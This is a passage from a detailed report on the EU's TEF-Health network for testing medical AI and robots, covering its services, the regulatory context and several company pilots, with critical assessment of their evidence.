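# The TEF-Health service catalogue for testing and validating medical AI

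## 2023–2024: how TEF-Health was set up and served its first company

TEF-Health, short for Testing and Experimentation Facility for Health AI and Robotics, is a European network of hospitals, universities, research centres and testing bodies. It sells testing and advice to companies that develop medical AI and robots. Charité, the Berlin university hospital, coordinates the network. The EU, member states and the partners fund it from January 2023 to December 2027. Its public catalogue held 346 services from 35 institutions in August 2026, according to TEF-Health's *Impact* page. The services range from hourly advice on statistics to functional tests of surgical robots.

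### What a company with a working product still lacks

A small company can build a medical AI product with a few engineers and a collection of scans, but it rarely has what it needs to show that the product is safe and useful, such as patient data from hospitals it has never worked with, clinicians with time to try the product, and a ward or operating room to try it in. In 2021 the European Commission asked workshop participants what gaps a health testing facility should fill. Their answers, recorded in *Healthcare AI TEF workshops Slido results*, included good data, places to test in laboratories or hospitals, and a clearer route through the device rules. One participant also asked who would reimburse the product once it was on sale.

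CETIC, a Belgian computing research centre in the network, described much the same difficulties at a June 2025 webinar summarised in EBRAINS's *Service Provider’s Pitches #1*. It said that small firms lack high-quality standardised data, struggle to set up rigorous tests in-house and often have a limited understanding of their legal obligations.

In the EU, software meant for diagnosis or treatment is a medical device. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), EU Regulation 2017/745, sets the requirements it must meet before sale and the evidence its maker needs. Devices fall into four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. The maker of an ordinary class I device may itself declare that the device meets the rules. For class IIa and above, the maker needs a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is normally class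 IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage someone's health or lead to surgery, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

In the conformity assessment, the notified body examines the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning its documented procedures for design, risk, production and complaints. It also examines the technical file on the device, including the clinical evidence. If satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the manufacturer can then put the CE marking on the product and sell it across the EU.

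The EU AI Act adds duties that concern the AI itself. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI in a device that must be assessed by a notified body counts as high-risk. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto et al., 2025) lists transparency, data governance, human oversight and robustness among the obligations for such systems. Besides showing that the device is clinically sound, a manufacturer therefore has to show where its training data came from and how the model behaves under stress.

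A report from TEF-Health can serve as evidence in a conformity assessment but does not replace one, so a company with a favourable report can still fail at the notified body. The Commission told the consortia bidding to run these facilities that the facilities would not replace certification bodies; TEF-Health's *Concept of Testing and Experimentation Facilities* reproduces this guidance. The health facility was to understand device certification and help companies prepare for it.

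### A network of nodes

TEF-Health is one of four Testing and Experimentation Facilities (TEFs), EU co-funded networks where companies test AI products in real or realistic conditions before selling them. The other three cover manufacturing, farming and food, and cities. All four launched in Copenhagen on 27 June 2023 with a combined €220 million, according to FIWARE Foundation's *Europe launches massive AI test facilities* (2023). Companies choose whether to use a TEF, and a TEF has no authority to keep a product off the market, so the article overstates the facilities' power when it likens them to a safety filter between new technology and the public.

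The Commission's guidance also called for a single consortium of nodes in each sector, with no more than one funded node per country. Every node had to offer both physical and remote access. Companies from any member state could use any node and would keep the intellectual property from the tests. The facilities were for products at Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs) 6 to 8, on a scale that runs from 1 (basic principle observed) to 9 (proven in use). A product at level 6 already works in the laboratory and now has to work in less controlled conditions.

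The health consortium began work in January 2023 under Petra Ritter, who directs the Brain Simulation Section at the Berlin Institute of Health at Charité. Its budget is about €60 million over five years. The Commission provides €30 million, and member states and participating organisations provide the other €30 million, according to the *TEF-Health* page of the University of Žilina, one of its Slovak partners. TEF-Health's call for applicants lists Belgium, France, Germany, Portugal, Slovakia and Sweden as national funders.

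Counts of the membership vary. Fraunhofer HHI (2023), a German research institute in the consortium, reported 51 partners in nine countries in March 2023. TEF-Health's *Unlocking Health* (2026), a brochure from the Belgian node, mentions over 50 partners and eight member states. The most recent full count, on TEF-Health's *About* page in July 2026, is 52 partners in ten countries, organised in nine nodes and working at 32 sites. The brochure may count only countries where a partner sells services, since TEF-Health put that number at eight in August 2026.

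The nodes have different strengths. The French node includes three university hospitals, an operating room and a motion laboratory for tests, and the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), the national institute for measurement and testing. The German partners include Charité, which contributes a 1,600-square-metre simulation and training centre, and the metrology institute PTB. Portuguese partners concentrate on hospital testing and help with CE marking. A company that needs a dataset, a usability test and a cybersecurity check may therefore have to work with partners in more than one country.

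TEF-Health's roadmap starts in 2023 with market analysis in neurotechnology, cancer, cardiovascular disease and intensive care. The first catalogues follow in 2024, including one for virtual testing (on datasets or in simulation, without patients or a physical site) and one of test centres. The plan for 2025 and 2026 includes quality criteria for data and algorithms, and price lists for each node with reductions for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). Certification pilots are planned for 2026 and 2027, and published standards from 2028.

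The pilots take up what Dirk Schlesinger, head of the TÜV AI Lab, called "agile certification" in *Prof. Dr. Petra Ritter, Head of TEF-Health*, a HealthCapital interview with him and Ritter. Auditors today typically come in once the product is finished. Schlesinger wanted auditing to run alongside development, which means bringing researchers, manufacturers and certifiers together early.

This version of the roadmap was on the website in July 2026, after its first stages had passed, so it is poor evidence of whether the project kept to its original schedule. The 2023 launch announcement is better evidence. According to it, all four facilities were to be open by January 2024, with some services available from July 2023.

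### The first service: LNE and Median Technologies

The first company to receive a service was Median Technologies, a French firm founded in 2002 that analyses medical images for cancer drug trials. It had about 230 employees at the end of 2022, close to the 250 at which a company stops counting as an SME. Around 50 of them worked in a newer unit, eyonis, which develops AI software for diagnosing cancer and was aiming for a class IIb CE marking.

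TEF-Health's *Success story* on the case gives the seller's account. LNE and Median already knew each other and resumed contact after the project began. Median qualified for the discount and wanted to strengthen its development process before the AI Act arrived, so the two discussed which of LNE's services would fit. TEF-Health doesn't say when the work took place. Because Median already knew LNE, the case is weak evidence of how well the young network could attract companies that had never heard of it.

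LNE first read Median's design documents, risk analysis and plan for evaluating the software, and noted where information was missing. It then asked about these gaps in a series of meetings with the team that builds the AI. The length of the meetings depended on the number of open questions. TEF-Health compares the meetings to a certification audit. Afterwards, LNE wrote a report on the strengths and weaknesses of the process.

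The questions came from a standard that LNE had published in 2021 for its own voluntary certificate, and LNE adapted them to the company. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* divides the work of building a machine-learning system into four processes: design, development, evaluation and maintenance. Agnès Delaborde, who headed AI evaluation at LNE, set out what auditors look for in each of them in a 2023 presentation, *AI Processes Certification*:

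- In design, the developer should have written specifications, acceptance criteria agreed with the customer and a preliminary risk analysis.
- In development, auditors check whether the training and test data are representative, well annotated and independent of each other, and whether the team can trace each version of the model.
- In evaluation, they expect a documented protocol and metrics, a search for possible biases, tests in real operating conditions, and different people in the roles of developer and evaluator.
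- In maintenance, the developer has to control any learning that continues after release and keep users informed.

A company that wants the certificate goes through a two-stage audit, follow-up audits after 12 and 24 months, and a renewal audit after three years. Median's service ended with the report, which TEF-Health presents as a step towards certification.

All of this examined a process and could not show how accurately eyonis finds cancer. Delaborde makes the same distinction about the certificate, which attests that a company has built its AI properly but not that the product performs well. A process review can still reveal problems with accuracy figures. For example, a reviewer who finds scans from one patient in both the training set and the test set has reason to distrust any accuracy figure based on those sets.

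LNE did look at performance later. At the June 2025 webinar, its project manager said LNE had advised Median on its quality management system and documentation, then evaluated the AI on validated datasets. EBRAINS gives no results from that evaluation. It also describes the product as analysing MRI images, whereas eyonis LCS, the lung cancer screening software that became the unit's first product, analyses low-dose CT scans. A customer testimonial published by LNE (2026) confirms that LNE evaluated the AI in eyonis LCS for Median. Such tests are now a separate group of services in the catalogue.

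### What has happened to eyonis since

Eyonis LCS is now on the market. Median Technologies (2025) applied for US clearance in May 2025 and announced its European application on 1 July 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the software on 6 February 2026 after finding it substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. In March, Median Technologies (2026) announced that the eyonis quality management system had been certified under ISO 13485, the usual standard for medical devices. The software received its CE marking on 3 July 2026 as a class IIb device under the MDR, with the French organisation GMED as notified body. By late October, Median Technologies was reporting progress with its US commercial rollout.

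The accuracy figures need more careful reading than the dates. The table compares the figures in Median's summary for the FDA (2026) with those in its CE marking announcement. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader or program flags, and specificity is the share of cancer-free patients that it clears.

| Measurement | Source | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone, 1,147 patients | FDA | 84.5% | 80.3% |
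| Radiologists without the software | FDA | 92.5% | 49.5% |
| Radiologists with the software | FDA | 93.8% | 53.6% |
| Company's figures, July 2026 | Median Technologies | 93.3% | 92.4% |

The two middle rows come from a study in which 16 radiologists read scans from 480 patients with and without the software. The gain in specificity was statistically significant, but the gain in sensitivity was not. The radiologists and the software used different cut-offs, so the table does not show which is better.

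Median Technologies does not name a study for the figures in the last row. In the same announcement, it claims that the software produces 68% fewer false positives. Median estimated this by comparing the software's specificity with the 76.4% that a 2021 review had reported for unaided radiologists, who were assessed on different patients. In the study for the FDA, the same radiologists read with and without the software, and it reduced false positives by about 8%. This result is for radiologists using the software, not the software alone, but it is closer to how a hospital would use the product.

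It is hard to judge how much LNE's review contributed to any of this, because TEF-Health names no weakness that LNE found and no change that Median made in response. The public record shows only that Median had its development process reviewed, then had its AI evaluated, and later obtained its CE marking from a separate organisation.

### The catalogue goes online

Median had found the network through people it already knew. Other companies could search for a service themselves from 1 April 2025, when TEF-Health opened a structured catalogue on an online portal. That was 15 months after the four facilities were due to be open, although the Virtual testing catalogue on the roadmap dates from 2024.

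When the catalogue opened, companies could book physical and virtual test facilities, obtain health data, get support for clinical trials, and buy advice on regulation, ethics and business plans, according to Politecnico di Milano's *TEF-Health launches its AI services catalogue for healthcare* (2025). Of the university's own 16 services, 11 were consultancy, three dealt with creating and assessing virtual databases, and two took place in physical laboratories, which suggests that much of the catalogue consisted of expert time.

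## The catalogue since 2025: testing AI models and getting access to patient data

The Belgian node's brochure of May 2026 is a good way into the catalogue, because it groups services by what a company needs. In it, TEF-Health uses six categories:

- providing datasets and checking their quality
- evaluating AI models on data or in simulation, before any physical or clinical trial
- regulatory and legal support
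- testing prototypes in controlled physical settings, such as a motion laboratory, without patients
- testing products in live hospital workflows, such as logistics or administration, again without patients
- clinical studies with patients

This section covers the first two categories, and the next section covers the other four. The boundaries between categories are loose. The brochure lists CETIC's computer model of a hospital sterilisation department under controlled settings, but the website lists it under virtual services. TEF-Health's online list, *Virtual services*, had 77 entries on 28 July 2026, up from 72 in the 9 June version.

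### Testing a model on a dataset

LNE, the French institute that reviewed Median Technologies' development process, also tests AI models themselves. In its main test, it runs the customer's model on a set of cases and measures how well the model performs. This usually takes about two months:

1. LNE checks the evaluation dataset, which it has either created for the test or obtained from a TEF-Health partner. In its dataset reviews it looks at features such as completeness, balance, diversity and accuracy.
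2. It writes a protocol that sets out the task, the metrics and how the test will run.
3. It runs the model on the data.
4. It analyses the results, including where and how the model goes wrong.
5. It writes a report with enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

A company can also buy parts of this service separately. LNE can review a dataset in about a month once it has the data. It also writes evaluation plans for customers to carry out themselves, but the results then don't come from an independent tester.

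In this invented example, a company's software looks for fractures on wrist X-rays, and the test set contains 1,000 X-rays, 200 of them with a fracture. The software flags 180 of the 200 fractures, a sensitivity of 90%. It clears 720 of the 800 X-rays without a fracture, so its specificity is also 90%. The evaluators find that 15 of the 20 missed fractures come from one hospital with an older X-ray machine. That hospital supplied 50 of the 200 fractures, so sensitivity there is only 70%, compared with 97% elsewhere, a difference that can't be seen from the overall figure.

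Fifty fractures is a small sample, though, and the 95% confidence interval around the 70% runs from about 56% to 81%. Multitel, a Belgian research centre, reports this kind of uncertainty in its performance test.

Who supplies the data also matters. Multitel uses the customer's data. Politecnico di Milano offers three options: the customer supplies ready-to-use data, the customer supplies raw data for the university to prepare, or the university obtains a separate set from other clinical centres. The third gives the best evidence of how a model will perform in a hospital the company has never worked with, because a good score on data from a single hospital does little to show whether the model will work elsewhere.

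### Noise, wrong inputs and simulated environments

LNE can add robustness and resilience tests to this evaluation, and also sells them separately. To test robustness, it artificially distorts the test data. For images, the distortions include electrical noise, blur from poor focus, and missing pixels, lines or columns like those from a faulty sensor. For signals recorded over time, such as a heart trace, LNE adds random noise. To test resilience, it puts deliberately erroneous data into the test set to see how the system reacts.

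To test robustness in the wrist example, LNE might blur the 200 fracture images and find that the software flags 160 of them instead of 180. To test resilience, it might add 50 X-rays of ankles. If the software rejects 30 but reports "no fracture" for the other 20, the company needs a better check on incoming images.

Most of the image distortions LNE gives as examples are camera faults. A company with CT software should ask for distortions that are common in CT, such as blurring when a patient moves.

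Robots need a different kind of test because their actions change what their sensors pick up next, which a fixed dataset can't reproduce. LNE's fully simulated bench, LE.IA Simulation, models both the device and its surroundings, so LNE can run many more scenarios than it could in a physical room. LNE also offers the bench through agrifoodTEF, the farming facility. The agrifoodTEF description, *LE.IA Simulation*, lists adjustable lighting, shadows and textures, as well as physical models of collisions and heat.

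LNE's annual report, *Rapport d'activité 2023*, lists the bench as one of three platforms. On the second, LE.IA Immersion, a real device reacts to a scene that LNE simulates with video projection. The third, LE.IA Action, is a real environment with movable scenery. TEF-Health counts Immersion as a virtual service even though the device is real.

Other partners simulate robots or patients. The Technical University of Munich trains and tests robot control software in a physics simulation. Politecnico di Milano generates synthetic groups of patients with realistic anatomy and blood flow, which a company can use to simulate trials of a device or train a model. The results depend on how closely the simulations match real bodies and rooms, so they can help a company prepare for a physical test but can't replace it.

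### Sending the model to the data

Genomic data are hard to share because a genome can identify the person it came from. Karolinska Institutet, a medical university in Stockholm, therefore asks a company to send its model. According to TEF-Health's *AI model evaluation and benchmarking on genomic datasets*, the company first signs agreements that keep the model confidential. Karolinska then tests the model on curated genomic datasets in a secure computing environment it manages.

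The metrics include accuracy, precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (also called sensitivity). Karolinska compares the results with those of reference models and writes a report. The patient data stay in the secure environment throughout, which also makes the test more trustworthy because the company never sees the data and can't adjust its model to fit them.

TEF-Health's description ends with a "use case example" about a biotech company with a model that predicts the risk of a rare neurological disorder. Investors and clinical partners want independent evidence, and they gain confidence in the product after the benchmarking. The example shows how a company might use the service and is not a reported result. It gives no company name, date or score.

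The service was on the 9 June 2026 list but not the 28 July one, so an interested company should ask whether Karolinska still offers it. By July, Karolinska had added other tests. One tests medical imaging models and typically takes four to six weeks. Another compares a model's performance across groups defined by traits such as age, gender and ethnicity, and takes two to three weeks.

### Measuring the quality of a dataset

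Under the AI Act, the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk AI system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Act gives no formula for measuring these qualities. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to measure them. Becker works at PTB, the German metrology institute, and many of the co-authors work at other organisations in the TEF-Health network. TEF-Health includes the paper's free website among its virtual services.

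The new paper builds on its authors' earlier framework of 26 aspects of data quality. It collects 60 metrics for the 14 aspects that can be assessed mostly with numbers, such as completeness, dataset size and the balance between diagnoses. Each metric has a "metric card", a short summary of its definition, its range of values, the kinds of data it suits and common mistakes in using it.

A single dataset doesn't need all 60 metrics, so the authors also drew a decision tree for each of the 14 aspects. In the tree for accuracy, the user compares the data with correct reference values if they exist. If they don't, a measurement of a blank sample gives an idea of the smallest amount that the method can detect. Without either, the user calculates entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a signal is, as a rough substitute for measuring noise. The authors expect this to happen often with medical data.

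They tried the method on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 ten-second ECGs from 18,885 patients. They used the trees to select 16 metrics. They also made three smaller datasets, each with a deliberate imbalance, to check whether the metrics changed as expected.

| Deliberate change | Metric | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 men and 1,000 women | Hill number for sex | 2.00 | 1.47 |
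| Traces from only one type of device | Hill number for device | 5.59 | 1.00 |
| 250 healthy records and 4,750 others | Imbalance ratio for diagnoses | 3.59 | 8.77 |

The Hill number is the effective number of groups in the data. It is 2 for equal numbers of men and women. With 80% men and 20% women, it falls to 1/(0.8² + 0.2²), or 1.47. The imbalance ratio is 1 when all diagnoses are equally common and rises as they become less balanced.

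This was a fairly easy test, since the authors knew which faults they had put in. Other results show how much judgement the metrics still need. The patients' ages spanned 298 years, because the creators of PTB-XL had recorded every age over 99 as 300 to protect those patients' privacy. The single-device dataset had higher entropy than the original, but it also had a different mix of ages and diagnoses, so the device may not have been the cause. The authors couldn't measure errors in the diagnoses, because most records had labels from only one person.

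The main limitation is that the metrics have no thresholds. Becker and colleagues don't say how low a Hill number can be before a dataset becomes unsuitable, and they leave the question of how each aspect affects a model's performance to future research. For now, the metrics work best for comparing versions of the same dataset. A company can put them in its technical documentation, but a notified body can't tell from them whether the data are good enough.

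### How a company gets patient data

A company that lacks suitable data can use an existing test set, pay to have new data collected or ask a hospital to extract data from its records. According to TEF-Health, University Hospital Martin in Slovakia offers existing datasets for sleep disorders, gastroenterology, digital pathology and radiology. Its doctors also assess the results a customer's AI produces from these datasets. Two Portuguese hospitals, in Porto and Coimbra, supply annotated data for testing and retraining. A company that wants to do both should use data from different patients for each.

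Fraunhofer collects new data at the university hospital in Erlangen, Germany. It prepares the ethics application and the consent process, has specialists annotate the data, and removes or replaces details that identify patients.

The third route has the most steps. CHU Rennes, a French university hospital, extracts data from its clinical data warehouse, a store of patient records organised for reuse in research. TEF-Health describes the process as a series of separate services:

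1. **Consultation.** In a session of about two hours, the company and the hospital discuss the project, the patients it should include and possible sources of data.
2. **Feasibility study.** A clinician checks that the medical question makes sense. Data scientists then search the warehouse for suitable data and write a report.
3. **Methodological advice.** A project manager meets the company every two weeks or every month. Experts can also review the research plan.
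4. **Ethical and legal advice.** A legal expert explains what the authorities need. The hospital comments once on each document, such as the study protocol or the data protection impact assessment.
5. **Approvals and contract.** The company needs approval from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, and a favourable opinion from the Scientific and Ethics Council. It also signs a contract with the hospital.
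6. **Dataset.** The hospital selects the patients and data, cleans the data, has an expert check that they make clinical sense and carries out a confidentiality check.

The hospital provides data only after the compulsory feasibility study and methodological advice. Legal advice is not listed as a condition, so a company with its own lawyers may be able to prepare the documents itself, but it still needs the approvals. This order saves small companies some wasted work because they find out whether the data exist before they start on the legal files. TEF-Health gives a time only for the initial consultation, so it is hard to plan a product launch around this route.

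By default, the company uses the finished dataset on the hospital's own platform. Moving it to another environment is a separate service. The basic dataset includes only structured data, such as values in a table. If the company needs information from doctors' notes or images, the hospital has to develop an algorithm to extract it, which is also a separate service. Rennes can also supply data from Grenoble's university hospital and other warehouses, or link its records to national data.

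The Health Data Hub, a French organisation founded in 2019, helps companies use the national health data system (SNDS), which contains health insurance and administrative records. It helps them define the project, design the protocol, meet the legal requirements and apply for access, then provides a secure platform for the analysis. Companies could apply for this help through a call in early 2026. The Hub also gives access to specialised databases, including UroCCR on kidney cancer and BNDMR on rare diseases.

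The choice between the two depends on the product. Insurance records can show that a patient had a scan and later went into hospital, but they don't contain the scan. They suit a company that wants to follow what happened to many patients. A company that needs laboratory results, doctors' notes or images to test its model will usually need hospital data. Some projects need both, and Rennes and the Hub can each help combine sources.

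### A review of a urinary infection tool

At the June 2025 webinar, LNE described how a company could combine these services. The company might start with a documentation review by LNE, then get data from a hospital and finish with a security test at CETIC, according to EBRAINS. The two published pilots in this area were narrower, and each involved one provider.

In the first case, the customer was a hospital, Clinique Saint-Luc Bouge in Namur, Belgium, which is developing software that predicts urinary tract infections. It asked CETIC whether the software could run reliably in a hospital. CETIC reviewed the hospital's data preparation, model evaluation and deployment plans, according to TEF-Health's *Accelerating Urinary Tract Infection Prediction with AI*. The review focused on MLOps, the practices that keep an AI system reproducible, traceable and easy to maintain once it is in use.

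CETIC made recommendations on exchanging data with other systems, keeping the model's predictions robust and deploying the model in a hospital. CoordinaTEF, an EU-funded project that promotes the four TEFs, published a second account, *Faster Detection of Urinary Tract Infections with AI*. The account says the hospital gained a clearer view of how mature its software was and what work remained.

Neither account gives the time the software takes or the time doctors wait for a result without it, although both titles suggest faster diagnosis. Both also leave out the model's accuracy, the number of patients in the data and the actual recommendations. The pilot is therefore evidence that CETIC reviewed the system, but not that the system detects infections well or quickly. Neither organisation reports that the hospital has started using the system with patients.

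### Security tests and the Kiwok heart monitor

An accurate model can still run on a device that is vulnerable to attack. CETIC checks software for known weaknesses, such as outdated components, wrong settings and open ports, and carries out penetration tests, in which testers try to break in as an attacker would. For robots and other connected devices, it can also attack radio signals such as Wi-Fi or GPS. It can first analyse the risks to decide what to test. LNE also offers a security evaluation, which covers areas such as access control and data protection.

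RISE, a Swedish research institute, runs penetration tests in its Cyber Range, a realistic copy of the IT systems that an organisation might use. It also runs exercises there in which staff practise responding to an attack. The exercises last from a few hours to several days, and the customer receives observations and recommendations afterwards.

Kiwok, a Swedish company, used the Cyber Range to test BodyKom, a mobile heart monitor that sends a patient's heart trace to clinicians for up to 72 hours. Kiwok needed evidence of the device's security for the MDR but didn't have the staff to run the tests itself. RISE tested the device's firmware (its built-in software) and communication protocols. It found vulnerabilities and advised Kiwok on how to fix them, according to TEF-Health's *KIWOK*.

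Kiwok says in the same account that "we can now mitigate cyber security risks" and that the work helps with development and sales. The account is more specific than anything published about the Belgian pilot, because it describes RISE testing an actual product and finding problems. TEF-Health doesn't say how many vulnerabilities RISE found, what kind they were or how serious. Keeping technical details secret while a device is in use is reasonable, but Kiwok could still say whether it has fixed the problems and whether RISE has retested the device. The test didn't measure how accurately BodyKom records a patient's heart activity.

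## The catalogue since 2025: laboratories, hospitals and regulatory support

A model that scores well on a dataset can still fail as a product. A surgeon may misread its screen, another device may interfere with its sensor, or the hospital's IT system may reject its output. Companies usually look for such problems first in a laboratory or simulated hospital room, then in a working hospital, and finally in studies with patients. TEF-Health's partners sell tests at each stage and help with the documents that a notified body reviews.

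### Laboratories and simulated hospital rooms

An electronic medical device has to work near other electronics without disturbing them or failing because of them, which is called electromagnetic compatibility. Multitel, the Belgian research centre, tests for interference that travels along cables or through the air. It tests for airborne interference in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs radio waves. TEF-Health gives the chamber's capacity as 1.5 cubic metres, so it suits a patient monitor better than a surgical robot. Multitel describes its cable test as pre-testing, so a company can use it to find and fix faults cheaply but still has to pass the formal test afterwards.

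The French and Italian nodes both have a motion laboratory, where engineers record how a person or a machine moves. The Italian partners specialise in robotic prostheses and rehabilitation exoskeletons. Tests there can show whether a wearable sensor measures the angle of a knee correctly, or whether an exoskeleton lifts an arm as far as it should, but not whether patients recover better with the device.

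Charité's 1,600-square-metre centre in Berlin reproduces operating theatres, an intensive care unit, a ward and a living room, according to TEF-Health's *Berlin Simulation & Training Center*. Actors, mannequins, virtual reality, 3D prints or donated bodies take the place of patients. The centre also has equipment from many manufacturers and an isolated computer network, so a company can connect an unfinished product without putting real patients at risk.

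TEF-Health outlines two typical projects. In one, Charité checks whether a product can exchange data with hospital systems, using simulated vital signs, patient records and a test database. This takes about five days of staff time. The other is a usability study with 40 participants, who each spend an hour preparing and an hour using the product. It occupies an intensive care room and an operating room for three days.

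Simulation allows testers to put every participant through the same rare emergency, which would be impossible on a real ward. However, participants know that the patient can't die, and they don't have other patients waiting, so a product that works well in the simulation centre may still cause problems on a busy night shift.

### A cataract robot in a simulated operating room

Manufacturers usually follow the standard IEC 62366-1 when they test whether people can use a medical device safely. It distinguishes between two kinds of evaluation. Formative evaluations take place during design, while the company can still change the product, and are meant to find mistakes that users might make. The summative evaluation comes at the end and is meant to show that the company has controlled the known risks and that the intended users can operate the device safely.

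Hospices Civils de Lyon (HCL), a group of French public hospitals, offers both. In its formative service for surgical robots, it provides an operating room, recruits participants from its own staff, writes the test protocol and runs the sessions. The customer receives recommendations for improving the design and a list of any new risks, according to TEF-Health's *Formative evaluation of surgical medical device*.

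The French company KERANOVA bought a summative evaluation of FemtoMatrix, its robotic system for cataract surgery. FemtoMatrix combines a laser, a robotic arm and an imaging system that shows cross-sections of the eye. It helps the surgeon cut a circular opening in the capsule around the lens and then break up the lens.

Station H, HCL's testing facility, recruited practising eye surgeons who matched the system's intended users. Each surgeon carried out predefined tasks in a simulated operating room while the team filmed the session. Station H then separated use errors from close calls and compared the results with acceptance criteria set in advance, according to CoordinaTEF's *Proving a Cataract Surgery Robot Is Safe in Surgeons’ Hands*.

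The article doesn't fully support its title. CoordinaTEF doesn't publish the number of surgeons, the list of tasks, the acceptance criteria or the errors, and it doesn't explicitly say that FemtoMatrix met the criteria. It does say that KERANOVA gained independent evidence for its technical file.

A study with few surgeons can easily miss uncommon errors. If 15 surgeons used a robot and none of them made a particular mistake, the true rate of that mistake could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. With 40 participants, as in Charité's example, the upper limit falls to about 7%. Even that would be too high for a mistake that could blind a patient, so manufacturers also need a risk analysis and design features that prevent the worst errors. Because the surgeons worked in a simulation, the study couldn't show whether patients see better after robotic surgery than after conventional surgery.

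### Tests in working hospitals

Fraunhofer can test the same robot first in the laboratory and then on the ward. At the university hospital in Erlangen, it tests social robots that guide patients, carry information or talk to people. The tests can show whether a robot understands speech in a noisy corridor and how much time it saves the nurses, according to TEF-Health's *Nursing services*. Some involve patients.

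Health Force, which develops AI agents for hospital administration, ran a two-month pilot at ULS Coimbra, a Portuguese public hospital group. The pilot did not involve patients. The company and the hospital chose a use case, observed how staff worked and wrote a test protocol. The agents then automated a monthly administrative task using non-clinical data. The partners checked the data before publishing an anonymised version on a secure platform, and met twice to review the results.

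Health Force's founder, Fadi Haddad, says the pilot proved that the agents "eliminate manual work in admin processes". TEF-Health's *Health Force AI Pilot for Hospital Administrative Automation* repeats the claim in its own words. Neither that account nor TEF-Health's shorter *Health Force & ULS Coimbra* supports it with measurements, such as staff hours before and after, errors, or the time staff spent checking the agents' work.

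The pilot also could not show that the agents are reliable, because a monthly task comes up only about twice in two months. TEF-Health rates the technology at TRL 6 after the pilot, one level below a prototype working in its real environment. The pilot is reasonable evidence that Health Force could run its agents in a hospital without disrupting the IT systems, though this evidence too comes from the company and its partner.

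ULS Coimbra has also hosted a pilot with Evalyze, whose software automates public-sector purchasing. One aim was to test how much the software reduces time and errors, according to TEF-Health's *Evalyze Pilot for Procurement Process Optimization*. Health Force would need the same kinds of measurements to support its claim.

### Clinical investigations

Only a study with patients can show whether a device is safe and effective in medical use. HUmani, a network of five Belgian hospitals, helps companies run such studies. It assesses whether a study is feasible, carries out the procedures, manages the data and provides statisticians. Portuguese partners offer small pilot studies, which test whether the approach works, and pivotal studies, which provide the main evidence for approval.

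The design of a clinical investigation limits what it can show. A study of 30 patients at one hospital can reveal a common problem but will probably miss a rare one. Without a comparison group, it also can't show that the device works better than existing care.

None of the published pilots with KERANOVA, Health Force, AllyArm or CardioAI included a new clinical investigation. TEF-Health says that Sonovum, which is developing a non-invasive monitor for pressure inside the skull, is now conducting a clinical study. Sonovum first tested the device in a biosignal laboratory at Fraunhofer IIS, where researchers can record several physiological signals at once. According to TEF-Health, the laboratory work took the product from TRL 6 to 8, and the clinical study is meant to move it towards "TRL 10". The scale ends at 9, so it is best to treat the levels in these success stories as rough descriptions.

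### An exoskeleton that reused clinical evidence

A company doesn't always need a new study. Under the MDR, it can rely on clinical data from an earlier device if it shows that the two are equivalent. The regulation requires a comparison of three kinds of characteristics:

- technical, such as the design, specifications, conditions of use and principles of operation
- biological, meaning the materials that touch the body, which tissues they touch and for how long
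- clinical, such as the medical purpose, the patients, the part of the body and the kind of user

The devices must be so similar that no difference between them has a clinically significant effect on safety or performance. The company also needs enough access to the other device's data to justify the comparison.

AllyArm, an Italian start-up, took this route with ALLY-06, an exoskeleton for people with severe movement impairments. It attaches to a wheelchair and helps the user reach for objects, touch their face or drink. The user controls it by joystick, app or voice. Politecnico di Milano compared it with BRIDGE, an earlier exoskeleton that researchers had studied in a clinical investigation approved by the Italian health ministry and ethics committees.

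According to TEF-Health's *Upper limb exoskeleton clinical evaluation*, the university found that the two devices had comparable technical, kinematic (movement-related) and clinical characteristics. AllyArm could therefore use the BRIDGE evidence for ALLY-06. TEF-Health doesn't mention the biological comparison, which the MDR requires even though it is probably simple for a device worn outside the body.

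Equivalence saves time and spares patients an unnecessary trial, but it adds no new clinical evidence. Any weakness in the BRIDGE study carries over to ALLY-06. TEF-Health doesn't give the study's results or number of patients, but it names the trial registration and a 2021 journal article where readers can look for them.

TEF-Health also says that ALLY-06 has been "certified as class I", which is confusing because manufacturers normally declare conformity themselves in this class. They need a notified body only for devices with particular features, such as sterility or a measuring function. Unless ALLY-06 has such a feature, no notified body had to check the equivalence argument before the product went on sale. Manufacturers must still prepare technical documentation and a clinical evaluation, maintain a quality management system and monitor the device after sale.

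### Help with a notified body's objections

CardioAI, by contrast, needed a notified body's approval. The software, made by XOresearch, marks and interprets heart traces. It was at an advanced stage when the company came to Instituto Pedro Nunes (IPN), an innovation institute founded by the University of Coimbra. The notified body had sent deficiency reports, which list gaps in a manufacturer's evidence, and auditors had found nonconformities in the company's quality management system.

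A nonconformity is a failure to meet a requirement. For instance, a company may have a written procedure for handling complaints but no records to show that anyone follows it. The company then has to find the cause, fix the problem and give the auditor evidence of the fix.

According to TEF-Health's *CardioAI Pilot for ECG Analysis and CE Certification*, IPN reviewed and updated the technical documentation, helped XOresearch answer the deficiency reports and supported the corrective actions. IPN also advised on the route to the EU market. TEF-Health says that the pilot achieved "compliance with MDR requirements", but it wrote this before the notified body had made its decision and before the product had its CE marking.

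Slides from a webinar the European Commission (2026) held on 7 July list CardioAI as a class IIa device with CE marking under the MDR, and its maker's quality management system as certified to ISO 13485.

This is the clearest published case of regulatory support leading towards a sale, because the notified body raised objections, IPN then worked on them, and approval followed. It is unclear how much IPN contributed to the approval, since XOresearch would have had to answer the objections anyway, and neither account gives the number of deficiencies or the time it took to resolve them. The pilot also didn't test how accurately CardioAI reads heart traces.

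Other partners offer similar help at earlier stages. Multitel draws up a plan for showing that AI software meets the technical requirements, HUmani helps with regulatory inspections and audits, and the Belgian research organisation VITO provides training in regulatory science.

### When one provider both advises and tests

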